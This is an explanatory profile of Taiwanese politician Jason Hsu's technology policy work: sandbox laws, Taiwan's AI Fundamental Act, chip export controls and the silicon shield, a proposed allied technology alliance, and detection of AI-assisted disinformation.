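# Jason Hsu on democratic AI governance and a Taiwan–US technology alliance

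## Hsu's career and the technology laws he proposed, 2016–2020

Jason Hsu (許毓仁) served in Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, from 2016 to 2020. He now works on technology policy in Washington as a senior fellow at Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. His proposals for democracies cover who manufactures advanced chips and who may buy them, how Taiwan and the United States should coordinate their policies, and how to respond to disinformation and Chinese AI models. He has written far more about chips, infrastructure and competition with China than about the safety of AI models, so "AI governance" in his work mostly means control over hardware, supply chains and markets.

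### Career and affiliations

Hsu entered parliament as a legislator-at-large for the Kuomintang (KMT), filling a seat from the party's national list rather than representing a district. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) held the presidency and a majority of seats throughout his term, so he could file bills and press ministries but could not pass a law without DPP votes. His advocacy for digital currencies earned him the nickname in the title of Forkast's *‘Crypto Congressman’ ex Rep. Jason Hsu*.

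After leaving parliament, Hsu moved to American universities. At Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, he led a team that designed a war game about a blockade of the Taiwan Strait. At Harvard Kennedy School between 2022 and 2024, he was an Edward Mason Fellow, earned a master's in public administration and researched semiconductor policy at the school's Ash Center. He joined the Hudson Institute as a visiting fellow in 2024. His current Hudson staff biography, *Jason Hsu*, lists his focus as American technological cooperation with allies and partners. His views carry some weight because he has worked on technology law in Taipei and now argues about it in Washington, where much of the policy that decides Taiwan's position is made.

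He has also advised two companies. Milken Institute's *Jason Hsu*, a speaker's biography from 2024, lists him as senior adviser on policy and international partnerships at Liquid AI, an American company that develops AI models. His work there included directing policy and regulation on AI safety and ethics. WestExec's *Jason Hsu*, an undated page from his Harvard period, lists him as a senior adviser to that firm, a Washington consultancy that advises companies on geopolitical risk. Liquid AI has a stake in AI rules, and WestExec's clients may have one in export policy. Nothing in the record links either interest to a particular argument he has made, but readers of his policy papers should know about both. The two roles are missing from Hudson's current page and from USCC's *Jason Hsu*, a 2026 biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, so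 he may have given them up.

### Chips, the silicon shield and Taiwan's position

Most of what Hsu has proposed since 2020 is based on the role of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design. Nvidia, for example, designs the processors that dominate AI but has no factory to make them. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. AI depends on these because training a large model means repeating simple arithmetic an enormous number of times across thousands of processors. A more advanced manufacturing process fits more transistors onto a chip and uses less electricity per calculation, so a developer with only older chips needs more chips, power and time.

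The "silicon shield" is the argument that this dependence protects Taiwan. An attack would probably stop the factories, which would hurt China's own electronics industry and give the United States and its allies a strong reason to intervene, so Beijing should hesitate. The protection lasts only as long as the dependence does, so onshoring (moving chip production to the United States or other countries) is a sensitive subject in Taipei.

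Export controls are government limits on selling specified goods abroad. In October 2022, the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since. The rules apply in Taiwan because TSMC's factories use American tools and software, so TSMC must turn away some Chinese orders it could fill.

Taiwan has little formal say in the international bodies that discuss AI governance. In 1971 the United Nations General Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic, and Taiwan has not been a member of the UN or its specialised agencies since. It does belong to the World Trade Organization and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. But when governments negotiate AI principles at the UN, Taiwan has to work through friendly states or adopt the result. Partly in response to this exclusion, Hsu later proposed a technology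 security alliance, a standing body in which Taiwan would sit with the United States, Japan and South Korea.

### The fintech sandbox

In parliament, Hsu focused mainly on how the law should treat new technology that existing rules were not written for. The best-documented case is financial technology, which involved a regulatory sandbox. This is a supervised trial in which a firm offers a new service to real customers for a limited time without every licence the law normally requires. The regulator observes the results before deciding whether to change the rules.

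WestExec's biography of Hsu lists the "FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Act" among the bills he "initiated and sponsored". Accounts from the time also credit others. Crowdfund Insider's *Taiwan Passes Legislation Creating Fintech Sandbox* attributes the wording to the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), Taiwan's financial regulator. Taipei Times (2017) named Karen Yu of the DPP as the legislator who initiated the bill, and AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Conservative Fintech Revolution* (2018) described Hsu as "a key backer". The biography may still be accurate, since Taiwanese legislators often file parallel versions of a bill, but Hsu seems more like a prominent supporter of a law with government and cross-party backing than its author.

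The Legislative Yuan passed the law on 29 December 2017. *The Legislative Yuan passed the Statute for Fintech Development and Innovation Experiment*, by the lawyers Chang and Jhou of the Taipei firm Lee and Li, describes the procedure. Anyone may apply, including individuals and companies that are not banks. The proposed trial must be in a business that normally needs FSC permission, involve something new, and promise greater efficiency, lower costs or some other benefit to customers and firms. The applicant must also assess the risks and arrange compensation for participants. The FSC consults outside experts and decides within 60 working days.

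A successful applicant has three months to begin and may run the trial for up to a year. The FSC can add six months, or extend the total to three years if the experiment would require a change in the law. During the trial, the FSC waives particular rules case by case, and the statute allows relief from criminal liability for carrying on regulated financial business. Taiwan probably used a statute, where Singapore had used guidelines, because a regulator's guideline cannot suspend a criminal provision. The laws against money laundering and terrorist financing still apply. The FSC can inspect the firm and withdraw its approval if the trial threatens serious harm.

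Customers must give informed consent, and the firm cannot contract out of its liability to them in advance. The firm reports its results within a month of the trial's end, and the FSC has three months from the trial's end to send the cabinet any resulting draft amendments. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that the firm may still need an ordinary licence to sell the service outside the sandbox.

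Hsu called the three-year limit the longest in the world. Global Entrepreneurship Network's *Act on Financial Technology Innovations and Experiments* found no available information on the law's effects or on how many firms had taken part, and reported critics' complaint that it was too restrictive. The sandbox could remove legal risks, but banks' lack of interest was another obstacle. According to AmCham Taiwan, the island's financial holding companies spent about US$42 million on fintech in 2016, or 0.37% of the Asian total, and many bank managers did not see the point of it.

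### Vehicles, cybersecurity and the first AI bill

The legislature soon applied the same technique to transport, passing a law on 30 November 2018 on experiments with unmanned vehicles, including cars, aircraft and ships. WestExec credits Hsu with an "Autonomous Vehicles Management Act", which is not the name of the law that passed, and does not describe his part in it. The enacted text is the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *無人載具科技創新實驗條例* (2018). Its definition of an unmanned vehicle requires a continuous two-way link to a human operator, who can take full control at any moment.

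This sandbox had a better record. By October 2023 the ministry had approved 18 experiments: 15 with cars, two with ships and one with a drone (王, 2023, *國際無人載具法制趨勢及我國沙盒法規驗證*). Most of the car trials carried passengers, including an employee shuttle for TSMC. In its own summary, *沙盒實驗推動成果* (2023), the Ministry of Economic Affairs counted about 48,000 kilometres of self-driving and 51,000 passenger trips. That is useful experience for regulators, but a small total for four years of applications.

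WestExec's list also includes bills on money laundering, digital tokens and the digital economy, as well as the Cybersecurity Management Act, which requires government agencies and critical infrastructure operators to keep security plans and report incidents. The list does not show which bills Hsu drafted and which he signed or supported, or which of them passed.

One item on the list, a draft "Artificial Intelligence Development Basic Act" (人工智慧發展基本法), has firm support elsewhere. Hsu and 20 other legislators filed it in May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and it is number 23371 in the parliamentary record. The copyright scholar 章 (2026), in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, identifies it as the first legislative proposal on AI in Taiwan. The bill did not become law, and Hsu left parliament the following year. In Taiwan a "basic act" is a framework statute that sets principles and tasks for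 the government in a field and leaves detailed duties to later laws. The word "development" in the title suggests an emphasis on promoting the technology, but neither 章 nor WestExec describes the bill's clauses.

### The Act that Taiwan passed in 2025

Other legislators filed AI bills in 2020, 2022 and later. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet body for science policy, published the government's own draft on 15 July 2024. The Ministry of Digital Affairs took over the draft in February 2025, and parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act on 23 December. Some English sources translate the same Chinese name as the Basic Act. According to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025), the KMT legislator Ko Ju-chun led the effort in parliament. The president promulgated the law on 14 January 2026.

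*人工智慧基本法* (Taiwan's Office of the President, 2026), as promulgated, has 20 articles. Article 4 sets out seven principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI. Development should be sustainable and serve people's welfare, and humans should keep their autonomy and be able to oversee the systems. Personal data should be protected and non-sensitive data opened for reuse. Systems should be robust against attack, and their output should carry suitable disclosure or labels so that people can judge the risks. The last two principles are fairness, which means avoiding biased or discriminatory results as far as possible, and accountability, both within an organisation and to society.

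The NSTC is the central authority. A national committee under the premier coordinates policy, and each ministry handles AI within its own field. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must promote a framework for classifying risks, and the ministries must then write rules for their sectors as the risks require. For high-risk uses, the government still has to decide who is liable and under what conditions, and provide for remedies, compensation or insurance.

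The Act resembles what Hsu had supported. It is the same type of statute as his bill, and Article 11 allows ministries to set up "innovative experimental environments" for AI products, which are sandboxes. Yet 章's history of the Act mentions Hsu's bill only as the first in a long series, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs' account, *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, begins in 2024. Neither account links any provision to him. The Act's seven principles have a closer precedent in the research guidelines that the science ministry issued in September 2019, whose eight principles cover almost the same topics.

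The older sandbox laws were more demanding than the Act in one way. The fintech statute named a regulator, set a deadline for each of its decisions, let it stop a trial, and limited what it could waive. The Act only permits ministries to create something similar.

### A law of principles and its critics

Taiwanese rights groups had objected to this lack of implementing provisions when the NSTC published its draft in July 2024. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a legal advocacy group, compared the draft to a train that could accelerate but had no brakes. The group argued that the draft promised subsidies and tax relief for AI but gave citizens no rights they could assert, named no competent authority and set no date for the missing rules. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* similarly objected that the draft listed seven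 principles without specifying how to carry them out.

Parliament fixed some of these problems. Article 2 names the NSTC as the authority, as legislators had insisted. Article 18 gives the government two years from the Act's entry into force, until January 2028, to bring its laws and measures into line. The draft had allowed ministries to set risk standards for their sectors, while the final text requires them to make risk-based rules as needed. The foundation had also feared that companies would escape responsibility by describing a product as research. Article 17 still exempts research from its liability provisions, but only until a developer tests a system in a real environment or uses it to provide a product or service.

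The central objection still holds, because the Act creates no individual rights and no penalties. The foundation had asked for a list of forbidden uses on the European model, but Article 5 instead tells the government to avoid broad kinds of harm, such as discrimination or damage to national security. Article 16 adds that uses that cause such harm shall be restricted or prohibited "according to law", which leaves the restrictions to other statutes. 章, who does not oppose the Act, considers the missing rights a worse defect than the missing penalties. The Chambers guide states flatly that the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector.

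Another dispute is over which law takes priority when laws conflict. The human rights association had warned that a draft clause against hindering new technology could override the protection of personal data. The final Article 11 still gives priority to the interpretation that helps new technology and services, provided that it respects the seven principles. 章 argues that the clause can have little effect, because under Taiwan's general rules a specific statute, such as the one on copyright, prevails over a general one. That reading is reasonable, but courts and ministries would still have to resolve the association's concern.

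The first steps under the Act have applied to the government. Chung (2026) reported in *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee* that the cabinet announced the national committee in May 2026, and that the premier told agencies to finish AI risk assessments by July and issue internal control rules within a year. The Ministry of Digital Affairs was meanwhile preparing risk checklists, intended first for the labour, finance, health and education regulators.

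## The Harvard years: chips and the proposal for a technology security alliance, 2022–2024

At Harvard, Hsu turned from Taiwan's own laws to where companies make advanced chips and who may buy them, which Taipei cannot settle alone. He published two essays on these issues through Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers, and a longer policy article in 2024 that proposed a technology security alliance. He wrote the first essay alone and the other two pieces with co-authors.

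### The essays of 2022 and 2023

*What the World's Most Important Company Must Do* appeared in December 2022. The United States had imposed its export controls two months earlier, and TSMC had just announced a second factory in Arizona and a US$40 billion investment. Hsu thought the expansion understandable, but in the text the Taipei Times reprinted, he saw "a limit to how far TSMC's diversification can go" before Taiwan lost its silicon shield. He advised the company to give up some of its Chinese business, pace its expansion abroad, and keep its most advanced chips in Taiwan.

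He also warned Washington that controls which cut China off from advanced chips entirely could leave Beijing with "nothing to lose by invading". Hsu considered China "almost certain to fall behind", because it could not buy the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. But even if China never learned to make the chips itself, a complete ban would end its dependence on chip deliveries, since it would have none left to lose.

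Hsu's second essay, *How America Should Support Taiwan*, written with the University of Chicago economist Chang-Tai Hsieh, is much more critical of American policy. Hsieh and Hsu argued in the Taipei Times (2023) that onshoring could "cripple Taiwan's economy". Factories cost more to run in Arizona, so TSMC would have to raise prices or accept lower margins, and might have less to spend on the research that keeps it ahead. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, had called America's reliance on Taiwanese chips "downright scary and untenable". Hsieh and Hsu also objected to such talk, which they thought undermined business confidence and implied that Taiwan was an unreliable partner. Instead of onshoring, they asked for a bilateral free-trade agreement and American support for Taiwan's entry into regional trade pacts.

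Two weeks before that essay came out, Hsu lectured at the US Naval War College on a "porcupine" strategy for Taiwan with Daniel Kroth, a graduate student in international security. Such a strategy aims to make a small country painful to attack, usually with many cheap weapons, instead of matching a larger enemy's ships and aircraft. According to the college's announcement, *Developing a “Porcupine” Innovation Defense Strategy for Taiwan* (2023), Hsu's plan covered cyber defence, drones and semiconductors, particularly TSMC. Chips fit the strategy less well than drones, which inflict losses on an invading force during the attack. TSMC's factories deter an invasion only because a war would probably ruin them.

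### Onshoring and the Arizona factories

In September 2023, five months after the essay with Hsieh, Hsu defended the Arizona project at a Washington panel recorded in Brookings' *Strengthening US Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience* (2023). The moderator asked whether American production would hollow out Taiwan's industry. Hsu did not think so, and was more worried that the project would fail, because delays made American policy look weak and gave Beijing material for disinformation before Taiwan's coming election. He considered packaging, the stage at which manufacturers mount and connect finished chips for use in devices, the weakest link. Chips made in Arizona would have to go to Taiwan for packaging and testing, which he said defeated the purpose of onshoring.

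By June 2024, Hsu had made success in Arizona part of his programme. He and Sam Reynolds, a technology researcher in Taipei, wrote in *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies* that it "should be a strategic priority for Washington" (Hsu and Reynolds, 2024).

Hsu's 2022 advice to keep the leading edge in Taiwan only partly reconciles these positions. If Arizona stays a generation or more behind, the world still needs Taiwan for the newest chips, and the shield survives. Taiwan has kept its lead so far. It began making 3-nanometre chips in 2022, well ahead of Arizona, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Needs Reassurances on Semiconductor Reshoring* (2025). As of May 2026, one of TSMC's six planned Arizona factories was working, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). But Hsieh and Hsu had also objected to the cost, the drain on research and the signal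 of distrust, and keeping Arizona behind resolves none of these objections. Hsu and Reynolds also do not make their support for Arizona conditional on the newest processes staying in Taiwan. The position may have changed because the co-authors were different, or because TSMC had by then committed itself to Arizona, so that a failure there would hurt Taiwan too.

Later events have strengthened the 2023 warning. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, and the Stimson Center found that this pressure had reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. Under a January 2026 agreement, Taiwanese companies committed at least $250 billion to new investment in the United States. TSMC has also started building an advanced packaging plant in Arizona, due to open by 2029, according to the Heritage Foundation's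 *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*. The plant would fix the weakness Hsu identified, but it would also remove one reason America still needs Taiwan.

### The argument for selling AI chips to China

The most contentious proposal in the 2024 article was to allow "monitored yet unrestricted" exports of high-end American AI chips to China. Some members of Congress wanted to ban all AI chip sales to China. Hsu and Reynolds argued that a total ban would push China to develop its own chips, and that if those chips became competitive, China would no longer depend on TSMC, which would weaken the silicon shield. Under their proposal, the equipment for making high-end chips would stay in Taiwan and allied countries, and Washington could cut off the chip supply entirely if Beijing crossed red lines. Controls would remain for military applications, but AI itself would not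 be a restricted technology.

Their evidence that bans speed up self-reliance is mixed. They cite Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who said the restrictions had given his company two dozen new competitors in China. Nvidia was losing sales because of the restrictions, so Huang had an interest in making that claim. They also report that Chinese factories were taking apart thousands of gaming graphics cards for use in AI servers, and that Nvidia was designing weaker chips to comply with the rules. Both workarounds leave China using American hardware.

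Their precedent is from 2015, when Washington restricted shipments of Intel's Xeon processors to Chinese supercomputing centres. A year later, China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, made without American chips. But a year is too short to design a processor and build a machine around it, so much of the work must have begun before the restriction. A supercomputer also needs only tens of thousands of processors, and a government can pay for it whatever the cost. An AI industry needs millions of chips a year at a price companies can afford, and China now has to make them without the best lithography machines.

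The link between self-reliance and the shield is also weaker than the article suggests. Chinese self-reliance would reduce what China stood to lose in a war, but not America's reasons to intervene. China's losses would still be large. Hsu and Reynolds put trade between Taiwan and China at $205 billion, and Hsu said at the Brookings panel that semiconductor components made up 90% of it. AI processors are a small part of that trade, so even if China could make its own, an invasion would cut it off from most of what it buys from Taiwan.

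### Whether Washington could turn off the supply

The plan depends on a threat to stop deliveries, but stopping them would not affect chips that China already has. A processor runs for years after delivery, so a government that expected to cross a red line could stockpile first. The research group Epoch AI found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of silicon wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025.

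According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 processors in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. For supporters of the controls, this is the main objection. As CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues, the controls restrict chips chiefly to limit China's access to the computing power behind advanced AI. Hsu and Reynolds discuss AI chips mostly as a source of trade and leverage, and say little about what Chinese developers might do with them.

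Beijing can also retaliate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* cites Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, as saying that America had to resume Nvidia's sales to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials. If China can get restrictions lifted this way, it has less reason to fear new ones.

Monitoring would be difficult too. Hsu and Reynolds want to keep American chips out of military use, but they observe that "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces, has blurred the line between the two. Hsu told the Brookings audience that smugglers were still bringing chips in through Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Unrestricted sales would remove most of the motive for smuggling, but inspectors would then have the harder job of finding out what buyers in China do with chips they bought legally. Hsu and Reynolds do not specify who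 would do this or which acts would cross a red line.

The threat would still have some force. AI developers constantly need more and newer chips, so a country that lost its supplier would gradually fall behind. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training, where they can get them, for at least the next few years, which supports the idea that sales prolong dependence. But the Chinese government can limit that dependence whatever Washington sells. Tom’s Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* attributes Huawei's strategy partly to American export controls and partly to a home market where customers increasingly have to adopt Chinese chips.

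### China's own chips by late 2026

China has made visible progress since the article came out. Huawei runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend processors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that its capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, up from 19,000 in June 2025. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has had less success with Huawei's chips. SemiAnalysis reported that using them had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company was still running its models mostly on Western hardware at the time.

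Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, the total computing power of Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Many of the Chinese chips also contain foreign parts. Horinger relies on the Ascend 910B and 910C, and a teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI's estimates imply that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory that AI chips need, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

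China is building its own AI chips, as Hsu and Reynolds predicted, but it is years away from the outcome they feared, a chip that can compete with Nvidia's and doesn't depend on TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's processors to trail by three to four years until at least 2030. A major cause is that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. This supports the part of the plan that keeps chipmaking equipment among allies. It also weakens the case for selling chips to China, because if the equipment controls hold China back, Washington has less need to discourage Chinese chipmakers by supplying their customers. But Hsu and Reynolds gave no date for their forecast, so it could still come true in the 2030s.

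### The technology security alliance

The alliance was meant to replace Washington's way of making these decisions. At the Brookings panel, the Korea specialist Andrew Yeo said the United States had presented its October 2022 controls to allies as rules they should simply follow. Hsu and Reynolds similarly objected to sudden changes in chip rules and to unilateral bans on lithography exports, even though they wanted the equipment to stay among allies.

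They described the alliance as a hybrid of NATO and NAFTA, the 1994 North American trade agreement. The United States would lead it, and Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and other regional partners would join. Security, commerce, trade and economic officials would work with companies that design, manufacture and package chips to coordinate supply chains, develop technical standards and train workers, in fields including AI, 5G and quantum computing. Washington would consider allies' views when setting export controls and outbound investment rules, and would announce changes early enough for companies to comment and adjust.

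A new visa would let skilled engineers move quickly between member countries. Hsu and Reynolds argued that it would not threaten American jobs, because chip manufacturing had matured in Asia and states such as Arizona lacked people trained for the work.

The proposals on this list fall short of the comparison with NATO and NAFTA. NATO members undertake to defend one another and NAFTA removed tariffs, but the article proposes neither a defence guarantee nor a trade agreement. Its alliance would be a consultative body, with a visa programme that Congress would probably have to approve. The United States, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea already had a semiconductor group, Chip 4, which Hsu had discussed at Brookings. The article does not mention Chip 4 or explain why a new body would work better.

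Hsu and Reynolds argue that the Wassenaar Arrangement is inadequate because its founders did not foresee global supply chains or today's mixture of civilian and military technology. Under this 1996 agreement, governments coordinate their controls on exports of arms and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Hsu and Reynolds do not mention that Wassenaar works by consensus and that Russia is a member while Taiwan is not, which is a stronger argument for their proposal.

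### Comparison with Pax Silica

The existing initiative closest to the proposed alliance is Pax Silica, an American effort to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Nothing suggests that Hsu and Reynolds influenced it. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. They include the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, and the European Union, whose signature the European Commission announced in June in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

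Taiwan, which Hsu and Reynolds had put at the centre of their proposed alliance, was not a founding signatory of the Pax Silica declaration. It attended the launch as a guest (NE Global, *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*), and in January 2026 it signed a separate joint statement with the United States endorsing the declaration's principles. At the June summit it was still a "non-signatory participant" (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit*, 2026). Focus Taiwan reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, had explained at the launch that Washington did not want to duplicate its existing talks with Taipei.

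The declaration is also non-binding. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. The declaration's text and the programmes announced by June 2026 cover only some of the functions that Hsu and Reynolds proposed.

| Proposed function | Pax Silica |
|---|---|
| Coordinating supply chains | Its main purpose, with a planned customs scheme for verified cargo |
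| Developing technical standards | Not in the declaration |
| Consulting allies on export controls | A general intention to coordinate enforcement |
| Early notice of rule changes | Not in the declaration |
| Training workers | Foundry School, a programme with Stanford University |
| Fast-track visas for engineers | Not in the declaration |

The most concrete item is PaxPass, a customs scheme to which the United States has committed $50 million. It is meant to combine cargo checks, automated risk assessment and faster clearance for trusted shipments. Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* describes plans for a similar system to track and clear vetted shipments through Panama's ports.

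Pax Silica also differs from Hsu and Reynolds's proposal in its approach to China. Hsu and Reynolds wanted allies to coordinate so they could keep selling AI chips to China on agreed terms. At the June summit, the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, said the initiative existed to keep such technologies "in trusted hands".

Taiwan now makes export policy mainly through bilateral dealings with Washington. The two governments signed a trade agreement in February 2026 that lowered American tariffs on Taiwanese goods and included provisions on aligning export controls, though Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*, treats what "alignment" requires as an open question. In June, Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026) reported that Taipei was considering much stricter controls to match the American ones. Unauthorised exports of AI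 chips to China were not then a crime in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* describes the penalties. Hsu and Reynolds wanted a "partnership of equals" in which Taiwan helped write the rules, but so far Taiwan has mostly adjusted its law to Washington's rules.

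## Disinformation, platform rules and Taiwan's part in AI norms

Hsu has said much less about disinformation than about chips. His fullest remarks come from a mid-2024 episode of the podcast Politics Possible, in which Feigenbaum and Popova interviewed him and Puma Shen, a DPP legislator. Shen had founded Kuma Academy, which teaches civilians first aid and how to recognise Chinese propaganda. Hsu's other appearances from his Harvard years add little on the subject. His lecture at the U.S. Naval War College dealt with defence technology, and the Human Rights Foundation's profile of him for its 2024 Oslo Freedom Forum lists no talk.

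### Hsu and Shen on the threat and the remedy

Hsu and Shen came from rival parties but agreed that China runs large disinformation campaigns against Taiwan and that generative AI has made them cheaper. Shen said that Google had removed 200 Chinese channels a day during the election campaign, and he thought China could not have produced that many without AI. He estimated that the main targets were three to four million Taiwanese with no firm view on whether to resist an invasion. Hsu compared automated disinformation to an autonomous weapon that operates around the clock, and said that Chinese campaigns also targeted semiconductor companies.

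Shen described a disinformation operation that Beijing directs, partly through paid agents who spread rumours at temples and markets. Hsu's own experience was with domestic opponents. While he was working on LGBT legislation, they circulated fake images and videos in which he appeared to spread hateful messages. He said the fakes did the most damage among his own supporters and stopped after he exposed them.

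Other evidence suggests that both foreign and domestic sources matter. *Taiwan's War on Fake News Is Hitting the Wrong Targets* (*Foreign Policy*, 2020) found that most disinformation in Taiwan came from within the country, and that officials had blamed China for one incident without producing evidence. In *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (2024), a study of the government's response to foreign information manipulation, Yu considers the mixture of foreign narratives and genuine domestic argument the greatest threat to Taiwan's democratic resilience. Yu advises officials not to accuse people of foreign collusion without proof.

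Hsu was especially worried about deepfakes, AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice. Shen thought China still preferred to steal real recordings and attach false claims to them, because that was easier. In Yu's account of the 2024 elections, which is closer to Shen's view, unverified audio and crudely edited videos had more impact than deepfakes.

Both wanted to prepare the public, but in different ways. Shen wanted to teach people the tactics in advance, the way police warn about new kinds of fraud. He answered claims that he was a CIA agent by joking about them. Hsu preferred to confront a false story openly, have technically skilled supporters spread the correction, and visit communities that were unlikely to see it online. He said that stopping disinformation was almost impossible and that checking it was "no longer the government's responsibility" but everyone's. Neither man called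 for a new law on platforms.

Hsu also wanted Taiwan's three main parties to stand together against China, but admitted that he had not found a way to do this. Shen's comparison with Ukraine helps explain why. He said most Ukrainians came to see Russia as a danger after it seized Crimea in 2014, whereas Taiwan has had no such moment and many people there sincerely regard China as the victim of American bullying. To unite against China, the parties would have to agree that it is the enemy, which is a large part of what they disagree about.

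### How Taiwan AI Labs looks for coordinated accounts

Hsu's technical remedy was Infodemic, a monitoring platform from the research group Taiwan AI Labs. He said that during the pandemic the team had followed tens of thousands of accounts that seemed to be hubs of false information. Many used similar phrases against the same groups in the same period, often while posing as Taiwanese. The team trained a model on these patterns to predict whether a person or a machine had written a message.

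The group's founder, Ethan Tu, described the method further in *How AI is Shaping Taiwan's Security, Society, and Strategy*, an episode of Taiwan Frontlines, a podcast that Hsu hosts with Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund. Troll accounts used to be easy to spot because they had no picture or history. Generative AI now gives them convincing profiles and lets them answer other users, so Infodemic looks at what accounts do over time. After separating the inauthentic accounts from the real ones, the group can see which stories the inauthentic accounts promote and which of those stories make real users angry or afraid.

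Hsu had a personal interest in the subject of his interview with Tu. The Human Rights Foundation lists him as a former chief initiative officer of Taiwan AI Labs, and on Politics Possible he described Infodemic as something "we built". Neither host mentions these ties in the episode.

The independent, peer-reviewed study *US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election* applied this kind of inference to about two million posts and comments on PTT, the bulletin board that Tu founded. It linked two users if both had commented on at least 200 of the same posts, then used an algorithm to find clusters with many links inside and few outside. One of the five clusters was well separated from the others, and its activity jumped at exactly 10 a.m. Comments from American internet addresses also peaked at Taiwanese hours. The users behind those comments might have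 been answering Taiwanese posts, or they might have been in Asia and hiding their location.

Patterns like these are good evidence that accounts act together, but weak evidence of who directs them, because a marketing firm or a party's volunteers could produce the same pattern. They also do not establish whether a machine wrote the messages, since paid staff can run a coordinated campaign by hand. Hsu and Tu gave no error rate for Infodemic in either episode, so listeners could not judge how often it mistakes a real user for a troll.

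Hsu asked Tu for one or two cases in which bots or synthetic media had "measurably shifted" public behaviour. Tu first cited a pandemic rumour that toilet paper was running out, which appeared in Taiwan, then Japan, Australia and the United States. A campaign could explain that sequence, but so could frightened shoppers passing on the rumour by themselves. Taiwan had an earlier toilet-paper panic in 2018, which 清流雙月刊 (2019), the magazine of the justice ministry's Investigation Bureau, traced to sellers who used false news of price rises as a promotion.

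Tu's second case was a set of videos, many in Mandarin, from before Hamas attacked Israel in 2023. They told the same story about Gaza with different actors and backgrounds. That suggests a common script, but Tu offered no measure of the videos' effect on viewers. He later described accounts that posed as Taiwanese and abused Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, who then accused Taiwan of attacking him. This case comes closest to what Hsu had asked for because it links the posts to a public reaction, but it still depends on Taiwan AI Labs having identified the accounts correctly.

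### Why Taiwan has no general platform law

Hsu then pressed Tu for solutions instead of more description of the problem. He pointed out that the European Union had passed laws regulating platforms and that Taiwan had debated doing so, but he did not give his own position. Tu supported European-style rules and proposed taxing platforms for the manipulation they fail to remove, as a government might tax carbon dioxide. He argued that fake accounts bring platforms traffic and revenue, while the government has to buy more advertising to get accurate information to the public.

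A carbon tax works because inspectors can measure emissions, so a manipulation tax would need an equally accepted count of fake accounts. Tu's group makes the kind of tool that would supply that count, which gives it an interest in the idea. His evidence that platforms profit was "a recent study" of fraudulent advertising on Facebook. He probably meant the internal documents described in Cavaglieri's *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads*. Meta, Facebook's owner, had projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in $16 billion in 2024. Its spokesman told Horwitz and Tham (2025) that the company fights such fraud aggressively and had cut user reports of scam advertisements by 58% in 18 months. But the documents concern fraud and don't show how much Meta earns from political manipulation.

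Taiwan's history makes a broader law difficult. The KMT government kept the island under martial law from 1949 to 1987 and jailed or killed political opponents, so proposals that let officials judge speech arouse suspicion across party lines. In 2018, the cabinet discussed making platforms remove disinformation within a short period, such as 24 hours. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights opposed the idea in *An Open Letter to the Executive Yuan* and called free speech the weapon against disinformation. The KMT caucus, to which Hsu then belonged, had already told the *Taipei Times* that it would not propose a law against fake news because such a law could limit press freedom.

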